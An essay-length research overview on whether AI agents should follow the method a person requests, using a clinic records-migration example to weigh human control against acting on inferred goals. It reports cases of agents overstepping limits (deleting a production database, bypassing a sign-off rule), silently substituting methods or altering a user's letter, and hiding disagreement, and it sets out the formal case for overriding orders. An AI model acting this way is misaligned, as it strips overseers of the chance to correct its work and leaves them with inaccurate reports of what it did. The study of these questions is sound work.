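# Following the Method a Person Asks For: Deference to Chosen Means as a Safeguard of Human Control over AI

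## Requests that name a method as well as a goal

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running programs, editing files, sending messages and querying databases. People who give an agent a task tell it what they want and often how to do it, naming a tool, an order of steps or a set of checks. The distinction between goal and method starts to matter when the agent has another way of reaching the same result and rates that way as better. If the agent then uses its own method, it may save the person time, but it also reopens a choice that the person may have thought was settled.

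For example, a clinic manager might ask an agent to move 4,000 patient records to a new system with the vendor's import tool, in batches of 200, so that she can check each batch. This would take two days. The agent has access to both databases and could copy everything directly in an hour. The manager's method is slower, but it gives her 20 points at which she can stop or correct the work. If the import puts allergies in the wrong field, she can find out after the first batch, while 3,800 records are still untouched. With a direct copy, she could find out only after all 4,000 were in the new system.

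### Principal, means and end

The manager is the *principal*, the person or organisation the assistant acts for and takes instructions from. The *end*, or goal, is the result she wants, in this case complete and correct records in the new system. The *means*, or method, is how the assistant does the task, including its steps, tools, order and checks. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a study of instructions that AI systems drop in long conversations, calls a constraint a "process" constraint if it governs how the system completes a task, for instance by requiring a verification step.

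An assistant can achieve a person's goal without following the method they asked for, and a test that looks only at results will miss this. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had earned a perfect score for its results, and found that 48 of them broke at least one procedural rule. Many of the breaches were trivial, but in some the model did the arithmetic itself instead of using the calculator tool that the rules required.

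The *inferred goal* is the assistant's estimate of what the principal is trying to achieve, based on words, context and past behaviour. The manager's request supports more than one estimate. She may want the records moved correctly and soon, or she may want records that she has looked at herself. Any method can be folded into the goal, in this case by saying that she wanted "checked records" all along, but the assistant would still have to work out whether she wants the batches or merely thought of them as a way to get something else.

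An *override* is the use of a different method from the one requested, without the principal's agreement. Whether a direct copy is an override depends on whether the manager agreed to it, not on how well it turns out. If she told the agent to move the records however it liked, a direct copy is not an override, because the choice of method falls within the agent's *scope of autonomy*, the agreed limits within which it may decide things without asking. *Deference to chosen means* is using the method the principal asked for even when the assistant judges another to be better, while remaining free to object. Deference protects the principal's *control over means*, her power to settle how a task is done by saying so, and to change it later.

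People who use AI agents complain about how the agents work as well as what they produce. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent departed from a user's expectations for how it should carry out a task. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the 6,623 failures extracted, and departed from the expected or approved course of work in 11.5%. The paper paraphrases one user's account as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." These percentages are shares of complaints, mostly from coding forums, and don't measure how often agents behave this way. Some of the ignored instructions will also have been about goals rather than methods.

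### The XY problem

One common and legitimate reason to look past a requested method is that people often ask for the wrong thing. Technical forums use the term "XY problem" for asking about an attempted solution instead of the underlying problem. According to the website xyproblem.info, this usually happens when a person doesn't know how to solve a problem, settles on a step that seems likely to help, gets stuck, and asks about that step. Helpers are puzzled by the strange request and only learn much later what the real problem is.

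The site's best example is a person who asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper gives him the command but, unsure why anyone would want three characters, asks whether he is after the file extension. He says yes. Extensions are not always three letters long, so the command would print "peg" for "photo.jpeg", and the helper gives him another that prints whatever follows the last dot. Looking past the request clearly helped, and the helper confirmed the person's goal before offering a different command.

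In *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, Eric Raymond (2001) advises askers, "Describe the goal, not the step." His example is someone who asks how to make a drawing program's colour picker accept a hexadecimal value. If they had started with their goal, replacing an image's colour table, a reader could have suggested a better tool.

Most people don't ask questions well, so whoever answers has to work out what they need. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this, using 8,115 queries in which the stated request differs from the intended one. One user wants to parse XML, a structured data format, with text-matching patterns that break on complex files. Another wants to hammer in a screw. A third asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the problem is that the cupcakes are too warm. According to the paper, a cooperative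 reply answers the stated request where possible, names the misconception, and offers an alternative that serves the underlying goal. Such a reply only gives information and advice, and the person still chooses the method and carries it out.

A diagnosis of an XY problem can also be wrong. Yerukola and colleagues started from 1,994 forum threads where someone had raised the XY problem, and had a language model judge whether the literal answer or the redirected one would help more. They dropped 253 threads, about one in eight, because the model judged the literal answer better. So even when an experienced forum user suspects that the asker has misunderstood the problem, the asker sometimes just wants what they asked for.

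The manager may already know that databases can be copied. Her request looks like an XY problem to the agent because she asked for a slow, roundabout method and didn't mention a faster one. But an XY problem requires a misconception, and the slowness of her method isn't evidence that she has one.

### Decision, suggestion or incidental wording

Suppose her message had read: "Open the import tool from the shortcut on my desktop and bring the records over 200 at a time so I can check each batch. Mornings are probably quietest." The message mentions three features of the method, and she cares about them to very different degrees. Importing in batches of 200 is a decision, which she expects the agent to follow. Working in the morning is a suggestion, a guess she would readily give up. The desktop shortcut is incidental wording, included because she had to describe the task somehow, and she will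 neither notice nor care if the agent starts the same tool another way.

Phrasing is the most obvious sign of whether a named method is a requirement or a suggestion. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added misleading advice to tasks for agents, worded as a confident suggestion ("I think the issue is in...") rather than a hard request, so that the original task still stood and an agent was free to reject the advice. For one set of software bugs, it also used a model to separate the description of the problem, such as error logs and expected behaviour, from the user's direction, meaning any proposed fix or guess at the cause. Agents that treat such a guess as binding can do badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0% when the bad advice was added to the prompt.

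Their material suggests that whether a requested method rests on a belief the agent can test is a firmer guide than phrasing. If it does, the method is more likely to be a suggestion, or a decision the person would want to revisit on learning the facts. The agent can test a guess about where a bug lies, for example, but no inspection of the database will refute the manager's wish to check each batch.

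A stated reason is even stronger evidence that the method matters, especially when the alternative would defeat that reason. If the principal asks for batches "so that I can check each batch", a direct copy leaves her no batches to check. The method is also more likely to matter if she knew of the alternative and passed it over, accepted a visible drawback to have things done her way, or already approved a plan containing the step. For the same reason, xyproblem.info advises askers to say which solutions they have ruled out and why. A detail is probably incidental if nobody gave a reason for it and it could change without anyone being able to tell afterwards.

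One could ask people to label their instructions. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning system that does this, with hard rules a plan must never break and soft preferences that leave room. In one example, a manager scheduling shifts has a rule that no worker takes two shifts at once and a preference for two consecutive days off. Participants saw the two types as serving different purposes, which suggests that people can tell their decisions from their preferences when a system gives them a place to say so. Ordinary requests seldom have such a place, and polite wording can make a decision sound like a preference. For example, an employer who writes "maybe do it in batches?" may well have already decided on batches.

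### Five responses

If an agent concludes that the person chose the batches deliberately, but still thinks the direct copy is better, it has five options.

| Response | What the agent does at the clinic | Who settles the method |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Imports the records in 20 batches, leaving her time to check each | The manager |
| Comply while objecting | Does the same, and tells her that a direct copy would take an hour | The manager, who now knows of the alternative |
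| Propose an alternative and wait | Describes the direct copy and moves nothing until she answers | The manager |
| Override openly | Copies the database and tells her so | The agent, though she can protest afterwards |
| Substitute silently | Copies the database and reports only that the records are in place | The agent, and she doesn't know it |

The first two differ only in what the manager learns, but that difference is easy to undervalue. Wu and colleagues examined simulated customer-service conversations in which three Gemini models had recognised, in their private reasoning, that the user's idea was flawed or against policy. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the model, the agent never told the user it disagreed. A principal who hears no objection may reasonably assume there is none.

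A blog post, EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), gives an example of an agent proposing a change and waiting for approval. The user asks the agent to fix a faulty scrollbar, but first to find the cause and propose the smallest reasonable fix. The agent replies that it could change three lines on one page or alter a layout component that 11 pages share, and recommends the three lines. It changes the code only after the user approves. Mittal and colleagues found that users complained about agents that asked when they should have proceeded, but these cases made up 1.2% of the failures, compared with 4.2% for agents that took consequential steps without asking.

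Both kinds of override put the agent's choice into effect before the manager has any say. After an open override, she can still object, restore a backup or stop using the agent. A *silent substitution* can leave her unaware of the change even if the agent says nothing false, since "all 4,000 records are now in the new system" would be true. She would probably go on believing that she could have stopped the import at any of 20 points.

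### Deference is not literalism

Requests always leave things unsaid, and a competent person fills the gaps with a reasonable guess or asks. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, give the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend pours a cup or buys one, and doesn't bring a bag of raw beans or take a stranger's cup, although nobody ruled those out.

The manager didn't say which records should go first, what to call the batches, or whether to retry if the connection drops. An agent that settles these points is carrying out her method, not overriding it. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that infers such missing details. When its human principal asks for "the red key" and there are several, it works out from the principal's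 movements which one is needed. When the principal has put out three plates and asks for forks and knives, it has to infer how many. In these cases inference completes the instruction. The same technique could also be used to replace an instruction, and that use is disputed.

An agent can follow the wording of a requested method so literally that it defeats the method's purpose. For example, it could use the import tool in batches of exactly 200 but run all 20 batches back to back overnight. This would satisfy the instructions about tool and batch size but give the manager no chance to check anything.

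Some cases are borderline. If the import tool accepts at most 150 records at a time, the agent cannot use the batch size she asked for. Running 27 smaller batches, and telling her, keeps her checks and changes only the batch size. Switching to the direct copy because "the requested method failed" discards the part of her method she gave a reason for. The usual test is what a reasonable person would expect. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) also uses this test, defining overeagerness as surprising, sometimes reckless action that goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect, in pursuit of the user's own goals.

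### Two positions

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) asks whether human control consists in dictating what other things do or in achieving what we want. The manager has both kinds of control if the agent follows her method and the records arrive intact, but only the second kind if the agent overrides her method and succeeds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, includes a closely related loss scenario in which an AI does not carry out an instruction because it understands the objectives better than its controller does and has found other ways to meet them. In the paper's example, the AI refuses because obeying would create a hazard, whereas the agent at the clinic would only be saving time.

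On the control view, an assistant should use the method its principal has chosen even when it thinks another is better, though it should say so. If assistants routinely override these choices, people lose control over how things are done, even if every result is good, and the loss grows as assistants become more capable.

On the inferred-goal view, an instruction is evidence of what the principal wants, and the assistant should act on its best estimate of that. The assistant may therefore depart from the requested method when the evidence as a whole favours another. The formal version of this view comes from assistance games, which are models in which a human and a machine share one objective that only the human knows.

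## How routine override removes control over how things are done

The control view rests on an argument that starts with single tasks and ends with whole professions. It has five premises:

1. Choosing a method is a decision, and it often carries purposes the principal hasn't stated.
2. A more capable assistant more often finds a method it rates above the requested one, so it overrides more often.
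3. Once override is routine, an instruction about method no longer settles anything and becomes one input to the assistant's choice.
4. Checking results doesn't restore the lost power, because the principal loses the points at which she could intervene, the understanding she would need to correct the work, and the skill to take it back.
5. When many assistants make the same substitutions, practice shifts across a whole field without anyone deciding that it should.

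None of the premises requires a hostile or incompetent assistant, so the argument applies to a very good one too.

### Choosing a method is a decision

The clinic manager gave her reason for the batches, but people often don't, and sometimes they have never put their reasons into words. For example, a government that consults the public on a proposed law may receive thousands of replies, which someone has to sort into themes. benjosaur, a blogger who builds AI tools in government, argues in *Does the human still make the decision?* that this seemingly clerical work takes judgement and always discards information, and that the themes then limit which policies look reasonable. A minister who asked for civil servants to read the replies but got an AI's sorting instead would still make the final decision, but perhaps from a different set of options. benjosaur concedes that people also sort replies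 differently, so a different outcome wouldn't by itself prove that anyone had lost control.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear on one action at one moment, from distal reasons, such as a person's plans, values and duties. In its main example, an agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting for her, it has a sensible reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week it disproportionately turns away students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. She cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she never wrote that commitment down. An instruction to check with her before turning anyone away would have protected it. An agent that considered those checks a waste of time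 might well not have known what they were for.

Some methods have no such purpose, as with the desktop shortcut. An assistant could safely ignore these incidental instructions if it could always tell them from the purposeful ones. The argument assumes only that an assistant sometimes can't tell them apart.

### Whether capability leads to more override

Suppose each alternative an assistant thinks of has an independent 5% chance of looking better to it than the requested method. An assistant that thinks of ten alternatives will then prefer at least one of them to the requested method about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one that thinks of 50 will do so about 92% of the time. Real alternatives resemble one another, which lowers these figures, and a more capable assistant may also see merits in the requested method that a weaker one would miss. Even so, more capable assistants seem likely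 to prefer their own methods more often, because they think of more alternatives.

But a model can prefer another course without acting on that preference. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models each talk through a staffing decision with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. After ten rounds, the executive changed direction and asked for a message to carry out the change, such as an offer to reinstate the employee. GPT-5.5 supplied the message in all 45 of its runs, although it made unrequested changes to nine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied it in four of its 45. When the executive then asked for their opinions, the models gave a view based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 had its own view as often as Claude did, but mostly kept it out of the message.

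These messages concerned what the executive had decided rather than how to do it, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that training and circumstances matter a great deal. In another of Yang's scenarios, a simulated founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 13 of 15 runs, GPT-5.4 wrote an email that only postponed the stock-market listing.

The premise therefore holds for an assistant that always uses the method it rates highest. A theorem that obedience falls as the assistant's inference improves in assistance games also applies to an assistant that acts on its own best estimate. A developer could instead train a very capable assistant to say which method it prefers but still use the one requested.

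### When an instruction becomes one input among several

An assistant can follow most instructions and still leave the person giving them with little control. For example, an assistant might use the method its manager requests in 90 tasks out of 100, only because it already preferred that method, and override her in the other ten. Its record looks obedient, but it followed its own preference in all 100 tasks, and it would have ignored her if she had requested a method it disliked in any of the 90.

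In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the principle, drawn from the debate about autonomous weapons, that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. One of their examples is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an assistant that matches a person's instructions only because it agrees with them fails the tracking condition, because it will stop matching them when it disagrees.

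However, tracking supports the control view less than that comparison suggests. The condition concerns reasons, so an assistant can satisfy it while setting aside an instruction, if it does so because it has correctly understood the person's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow a system to track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of the user's, and they expect a self-driving car to obey traffic law over a driver's idiosyncratic reading of it.

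Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines power in a way that suits the control view better. Oberman models a person who receives advice from an AI, and measures her power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the AI says:

W_u(x, ε) = max over π, min over σ, of V_u(x, ε; π, σ)

Here u is what she wants, x is her situation, ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, and V is the value she gets. She picks the plan π that is best for her if the AI sends the messages σ that are worst for her. Oberman proves that if the AI can recommend anything she could do herself, then whatever she wants, a higher ε can lower the value she is guaranteed but never raise it.

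The definition also applies to an agent that takes instructions if ε is the share of methods the agent decides on its own judgement, whatever the manager has asked for. Suppose the chance to check each batch is worth 1 to her and losing it is worth 0. She can then guarantee herself 1 − ε, which is 0.9 if the agent decides one method in ten and 0.4 if it decides six in ten. If it decides all of them, her guarantee is 0, even if it happens to choose to work in batches every time.

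Oberman deliberately assumes the worst of the AI. The measure follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. Anyone who rejects that idea will prefer to measure how well things turn out on average, and by that measure a reliable assistant that overrides her may leave her better off. Much of the disagreement between the control view and the inferred-goal view is about which measure to use.

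The premise's claim that an instruction settles nothing is also too strong. An assistant that gives way whenever the person repeats herself leaves her in control, but having to ask twice may be a serious burden. Yang also ran an experiment in which 360 people managed a fictional investment and then told an AI assistant to write a letter cancelling it. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 88.3% of participants sent it. In four other versions, the assistant first questioned the decision, resisted it, or asked whether participants wanted its view, and they could get the letter at once by repeating the instruction. Between 47% and 61% sent it in these versions.

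Some of those people had changed their minds, which an honest objection should allow. Still, the result is a problem for the control view, under which assistants should also object. Yang didn't test an assistant that both wrote the letter and objected.

### Delegating a method and having it taken

People routinely let experts and tools choose the method. Clients leave many tactical decisions to their lawyers, and most drivers of automatic cars let the gearbox choose the gear. If losing control over methods were a serious harm, experts and good tools would seem to be harming people constantly.

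Delegating a method is itself a way of controlling it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority within clear roles and boundaries, as well as the handing out of tasks. A manager who leaves the method to the agent can take that authority back for the next job, while one who asks for batches has kept it. The agent might make an identical direct copy for both, but the manager who asked for batches has then lost a choice she meant to keep.

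People seem to feel this loss of control. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites earlier research in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, and could resist when the system started it. It also cites studies in which cockpit automation confused pilots by taking correct but unexpected actions, and it reports a similar reaction from students whose agent wrote files or sent emails without warning. Respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept the consequential decisions or the final approval. One wanted it to work "autonomously" but also wanted "to approve and review major changes."

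The line between giving and taking can blur with habit. Oberman describes a person who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't find the route alone. She still wants to get to the same places. In Oberman's model, reliance grows from one use to the next according to

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly each message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, reliance rises from zero to about 60% after ten uses and levels off near 83%. The driver never decided to hand over the choice of route, but no assistant overrode her either. Deference wouldn't have prevented this loss.

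An assistant that routinely overrides people's chosen methods might also take a lack of complaints about past overrides as permission for the next one. If it had made those overrides without telling people, the lack of complaints would not be evidence that they approved.

A different objection is that poor methods also reduce people's power. Someone who insists on parsing XML with text-matching patterns gets her chosen method, but the program breaks. If assistants always deferred, people who knew less about methods would achieve less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell when Wu and colleagues added bad advice to its tasks, which gives some idea of how much people could lose.

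Since a deferential assistant may object to a person's method, she can usually get the better one by agreeing to the change. This works only if she reads the objection and thinks about it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for verification start approving them without real scrutiny, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for agents that people supervise by approving their actions. A manager who faces 50 questions a day may do better to decide once to give the agent more autonomy over routine work.

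### What checking the results misses

Perhaps control over ends is enough. Baum and colleagues trace this idea to the management theorist Peter Drucker. In his model, a manager sets goals and constraints, lets the subordinate work without interference, and judges the performance afterwards. By that standard, the clinic manager keeps all the control she needs if she can inspect the finished records.

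One version of Yang's experiment tested this. Participants asked for a letter cancelling the investment, but the assistant wrote one that put it on hold. The full text appeared in the chat with the change unmarked, and participants could ask for revisions before sending it. Of the 60 people in this group, 52 sent a letter, almost the same rate as when the assistant complied. The group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than a compliant one. Seven people sent a cancellation and 45 sent the altered letter. Of those 45, 34 said they wanted the investment on hold and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so nobody can tell how many had noticed the change. The money was fictional, and people might read more carefully with their own. But participants had only one short letter to check, and the manager has 4,000 records.

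Checking at the end also comes too late for some faults. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents and found that what people could see, stop and undo depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. In another, Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off on production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The sign-off was part of the required method and was meant to give people a chance to stop the change.

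Wang and colleagues treat the amount of work between such points as a setting that people fix when they deploy an agent, so the same model can leave its users with more or less power to intervene. On that account, greater capability doesn't by itself remove the points of intervention, but an override can. An agent that makes the direct copy goes from 200 records between checks to 4,000 without anyone changing a setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a user at its highest level as an observer who has activity logs and an emergency off switch but no other way to take part. The manager would be in roughly that position for an hour, despite having asked for something quite different.

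As a rough illustration, suppose the direct copy saves 15 working hours, a mapping fault would affect every record, and each record takes three minutes to repair. Repairs would take ten hours if she caught the fault after one batch, but 200 if she caught it at the end. Working in batches therefore saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above 15/190, or about 8%. Harm to any patient treated in the meantime would lower that threshold. But a capable agent might well bring the chance of a fault below it, and would then be right, on this calculation, to prefer the direct copy. The lost checks are a weak argument against a direct copy by a very accurate assistant, unless the estimate of its accuracy is itself in doubt.

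A person loses understanding of how the work is done even when a fault is unlikely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system who can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may hold them responsible. The condition fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The manager who gets a direct copy is responsible for the records, but she knows the import tool and has never seen the agent's script. Unless one of the agent's developers meets the condition in her place, nobody does. Tomašev and colleagues describe the danger that a person keeps "nominal authority" without real control and is there mainly to take the blame.

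Loss of skill is a harder case for the control view because it comes mostly from delegation, even when the agent follows the person's method. A manager whose agent faithfully runs the import tool isn't practising with it either. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "paradox of automation", in which machines do the routine work and people are left with difficult cases they no longer have the practice to handle. They suggest giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, to keep their skills up. Deference keeps a narrower skill in use, that of choosing a method and judging whether it is working.

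The best answer to Drucker's model is that it assumes a human subordinate. Baum and colleagues point out that such a person absorbs an organisation's unwritten expectations and can explain, when asked, why something matters. Managers can't count on an AI agent to do the same, so Baum and colleagues want them to write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations should guide it, and when it must stop and ask. Some of these are instructions about means. An agent that replaces any method it thinks inferior could also replace the rule about when to stop and ask, and the manager would then lose control over ends too.

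So people can control what an AI achieves only if it defers to them on some of the methods it uses. It may not need to defer on all of them, and a short list of firm limits might be enough. Baum and colleagues warn that documented limits and regular inspections can become a ritual that gives only the appearance of control, and this warning applies to any such list.

### When many assistants make the same substitution

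If thousands of clinics use agents built on the same few models, those agents will tend to replace the import tool with the same direct copy. Batch checks could then disappear across the field. Vendors would have little reason to maintain the tool, and new staff would never learn it, although no clinic or professional body had chosen any of this. Fields have always changed without an authority directing them, but when spreadsheets replaced paper ledgers, each firm that bought the software chose to do so.

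Tomašev and colleagues call dependence on a small number of models "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it creates a single point of failure. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has a 1% chance of picking a method with a hidden fault. If they pick independently, about ten will use a faulty method. If one model picks for all of them, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but if the model picks a faulty method, no clinic will still be using another method that the rest could compare with or copy.

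*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It holds that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting and buying, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation. A government that depends on taxes needs productive citizens, and soldiers can refuse an order. As AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, and a loss in one system spreads to the others. People might remain rich while losing their say in how society develops. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even while each AI system successfully follows its own local goals, so good results on every task don't guarantee overall human control.

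Their argument also shows that deference alone could do little. The main pressure they describe is competition, in which firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that don't. Under that pressure clinics would ask for the direct copy, and a perfectly deferential agent would make it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found users who appeared to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word, though nobody had overridden their choices. Override also removes the option to resist competitive pressure, since even a clinic willing to pay for batch checks would lose them.

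It is also unclear how far such drift would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including that of Kulveit and colleagues, notes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it, which excludes temporary delegation. By that standard, the clinics could recover as long as someone still knew how to run a batch import and the agents would do it when asked.

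### Valuable in itself, or as protection

The argument can rest on either of two claims about value, which need different evidence. The intrinsic claim is that having a say in how things are done is good for people even if it improves nothing else. The instrumental claim is that control over the means protects control over the ends.

Research on work gives the intrinsic version some support. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a theory of job design in which control over timing, methods and decisions gives people a sense of ownership and makes work meaningful. The study's participants oversaw AI grading of student answers. They could choose how to do this, but uncertainty about what they had the authority to decide weakened their sense of control. These findings concern how people do their own work, and may not extend to the methods they set for an assistant.

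A direct test would vary only whether the assistant used the participants' methods, guarantee them the same result either way, and measure how much time or money they would give up to have their methods used. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures how well assistants support human agency, calls for randomised trials of such support and accepts that some users may prefer assistants that offer less of it. Even participants who would give up nothing could be less free when the assistant overrides their methods, because on Pettit's account a person can be dominated without minding.

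Researchers could test the instrumental version by comparing two groups over a period of months. One group would work with assistants that object but use the requested method, and the other with assistants that override it. Researchers would then introduce a fault, or take the assistants away, and see which group noticed the problem sooner and coped better. If the two did equally well, that would count against the instrumental version. Its defenders also have to explain why the protection stays worth its drawbacks as assistants become more accurate, perhaps because assistants go on misreading what people want or because lost skills are hard to rebuild. The intrinsic version doesn't depend on accuracy, but its defenders have to say how much worse a result people should accept for having things done their way. A clinic moving patient records would probably accept only a very slightly worse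 one.

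## The case for acting on inferred preferences

Some instructions are mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in the snow, the car should let her, but it shouldn't give control to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The command is the same in both cases, but only the owner's is a sign of how she wants the car to behave.

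The inferred-goal view treats instructions as evidence of what people want, which is an old idea in computing. Milli and colleagues trace it to the "Do What I Mean" software that Warren Teitelman described in 1970. The software corrected programming errors by interpreting what the programmer intended.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the view its standard formal model. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person and infers the goal that would explain their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this technique to build assistants. A robot that adopted the goals it observed might learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should be getting coffee for the person. The technique also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants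 help will explain, demonstrate and answer questions.

They therefore described a game for two players, a human and a robot, who have the same reward from the start. It has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Which records are in which system |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Her requests and checks; the agent's imports and copies |
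| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How likely an import is to fail |
| Θ | The possible values of a hidden parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants | Speed, or a chance to check |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | How well things go by her standards |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ, known to both | What the agent expects of managers in general |
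| γ | How much later rewards count compared with earlier ones | How much a delay matters |

The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. At each step both see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, even without being told to.

In one of their examples, a human does better by choosing what teaches the robot than by choosing what she likes best. The two make paperclips, each worth θ to her, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, a robot that started with no idea of θ and assumes she made what she likes best will estimate θ at about 0.25. It will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of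 each, the robot will conclude that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own two items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play its part in an optimal pair of strategies using only the current state and its belief about θ. Once it has updated that belief in response to an order, it no longer needs to remember the order. This is the purest form of the inferred-goal view, because an order affects what the assistant does only by changing what it believes the person wants.

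The game's reward depends on actions as well as states, so it can include a preference about methods, such as a wish to have records imported in batches. But the game assumes a single human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that with several humans the game is no longer fully cooperative, because each person may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

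### How much an order counts as evidence

Milli and colleagues use a simpler version of the game, in which the human orders an action at each step and the assistant decides whether to carry it out. They assume that the human is "noisily rational", meaning that she tends to order what is best for her but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability that she orders action a is

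P(a | θ) ∝ exp(Q(a; θ) / β)

where Q is how much the action is worth to someone who wants θ, and β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches zero, she always gives the best order. As β grows, her orders become random.

Suppose the clinic manager asks for batches without giving a reason, and the agent considers two possibilities about what she wants.

| | Value of a direct copy | Value of batches |
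|---|---|---|
| She cares about speed | 10 | 7 |
| She cares about checking | 4 | 9 |

With β at 2, a manager who cares about checking asks for batches 92% of the time, which is 1/(1 + e^−2.5). One who cares about speed asks for them 18% of the time, which is 1/(1 + e^1.5). Say that the agent, before hearing from her, put the chance that she cares about checking at 0.2. By Bayes' rule, her order raises this to

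(0.2 × 0.92) / (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.56

Importing in batches is then worth 0.56 × 9 + 0.44 × 7, or about 8.1, and a direct copy is worth 0.56 × 4 + 0.44 × 10, or about 6.6, so the agent imports the records in batches. The table compares this with two cases in which it doesn't.

| Belief in checking before the order | β | Belief after the order | Batches | Direct copy | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
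| 0.20 | 2 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 6.6 | Obeys |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 7.4 | 8.7 | Overrides |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.27 | 7.5 | 8.4 | Overrides |

The manager sent the same message in all three cases. In the second, the agent started out more confident that managers want speed. In the third, it had a lower opinion of her competence, so it treated her order as weaker evidence. Whether she gets the method she asked for depends on the agent's starting belief and its estimate of her competence, and she can see neither. The agent obeys whenever its final belief is above 37.5%, which requires a starting belief of at least about 11% when β is 2 and about 29% when β is 10.

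If she writes "so that I can check each batch", the agent's belief should rise almost to 1, because someone who cared only about speed would hardly ever write that. If she instead repeats the order, and the agent treats the repetition as fresh evidence, its belief in the second case rises from 0.21 to 0.57 and it obeys. In the third case she would have to ask three times. However, people also repeat their mistakes, so a careful agent would give each repetition less weight.

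### What an assistant gains by disobeying

Milli and colleagues define an assistant's *obedience* as the probability that it follows the human's order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the expected extra reward from acting on its own estimate instead:

Δ = E[R(assistant's action) − R(ordered action)]

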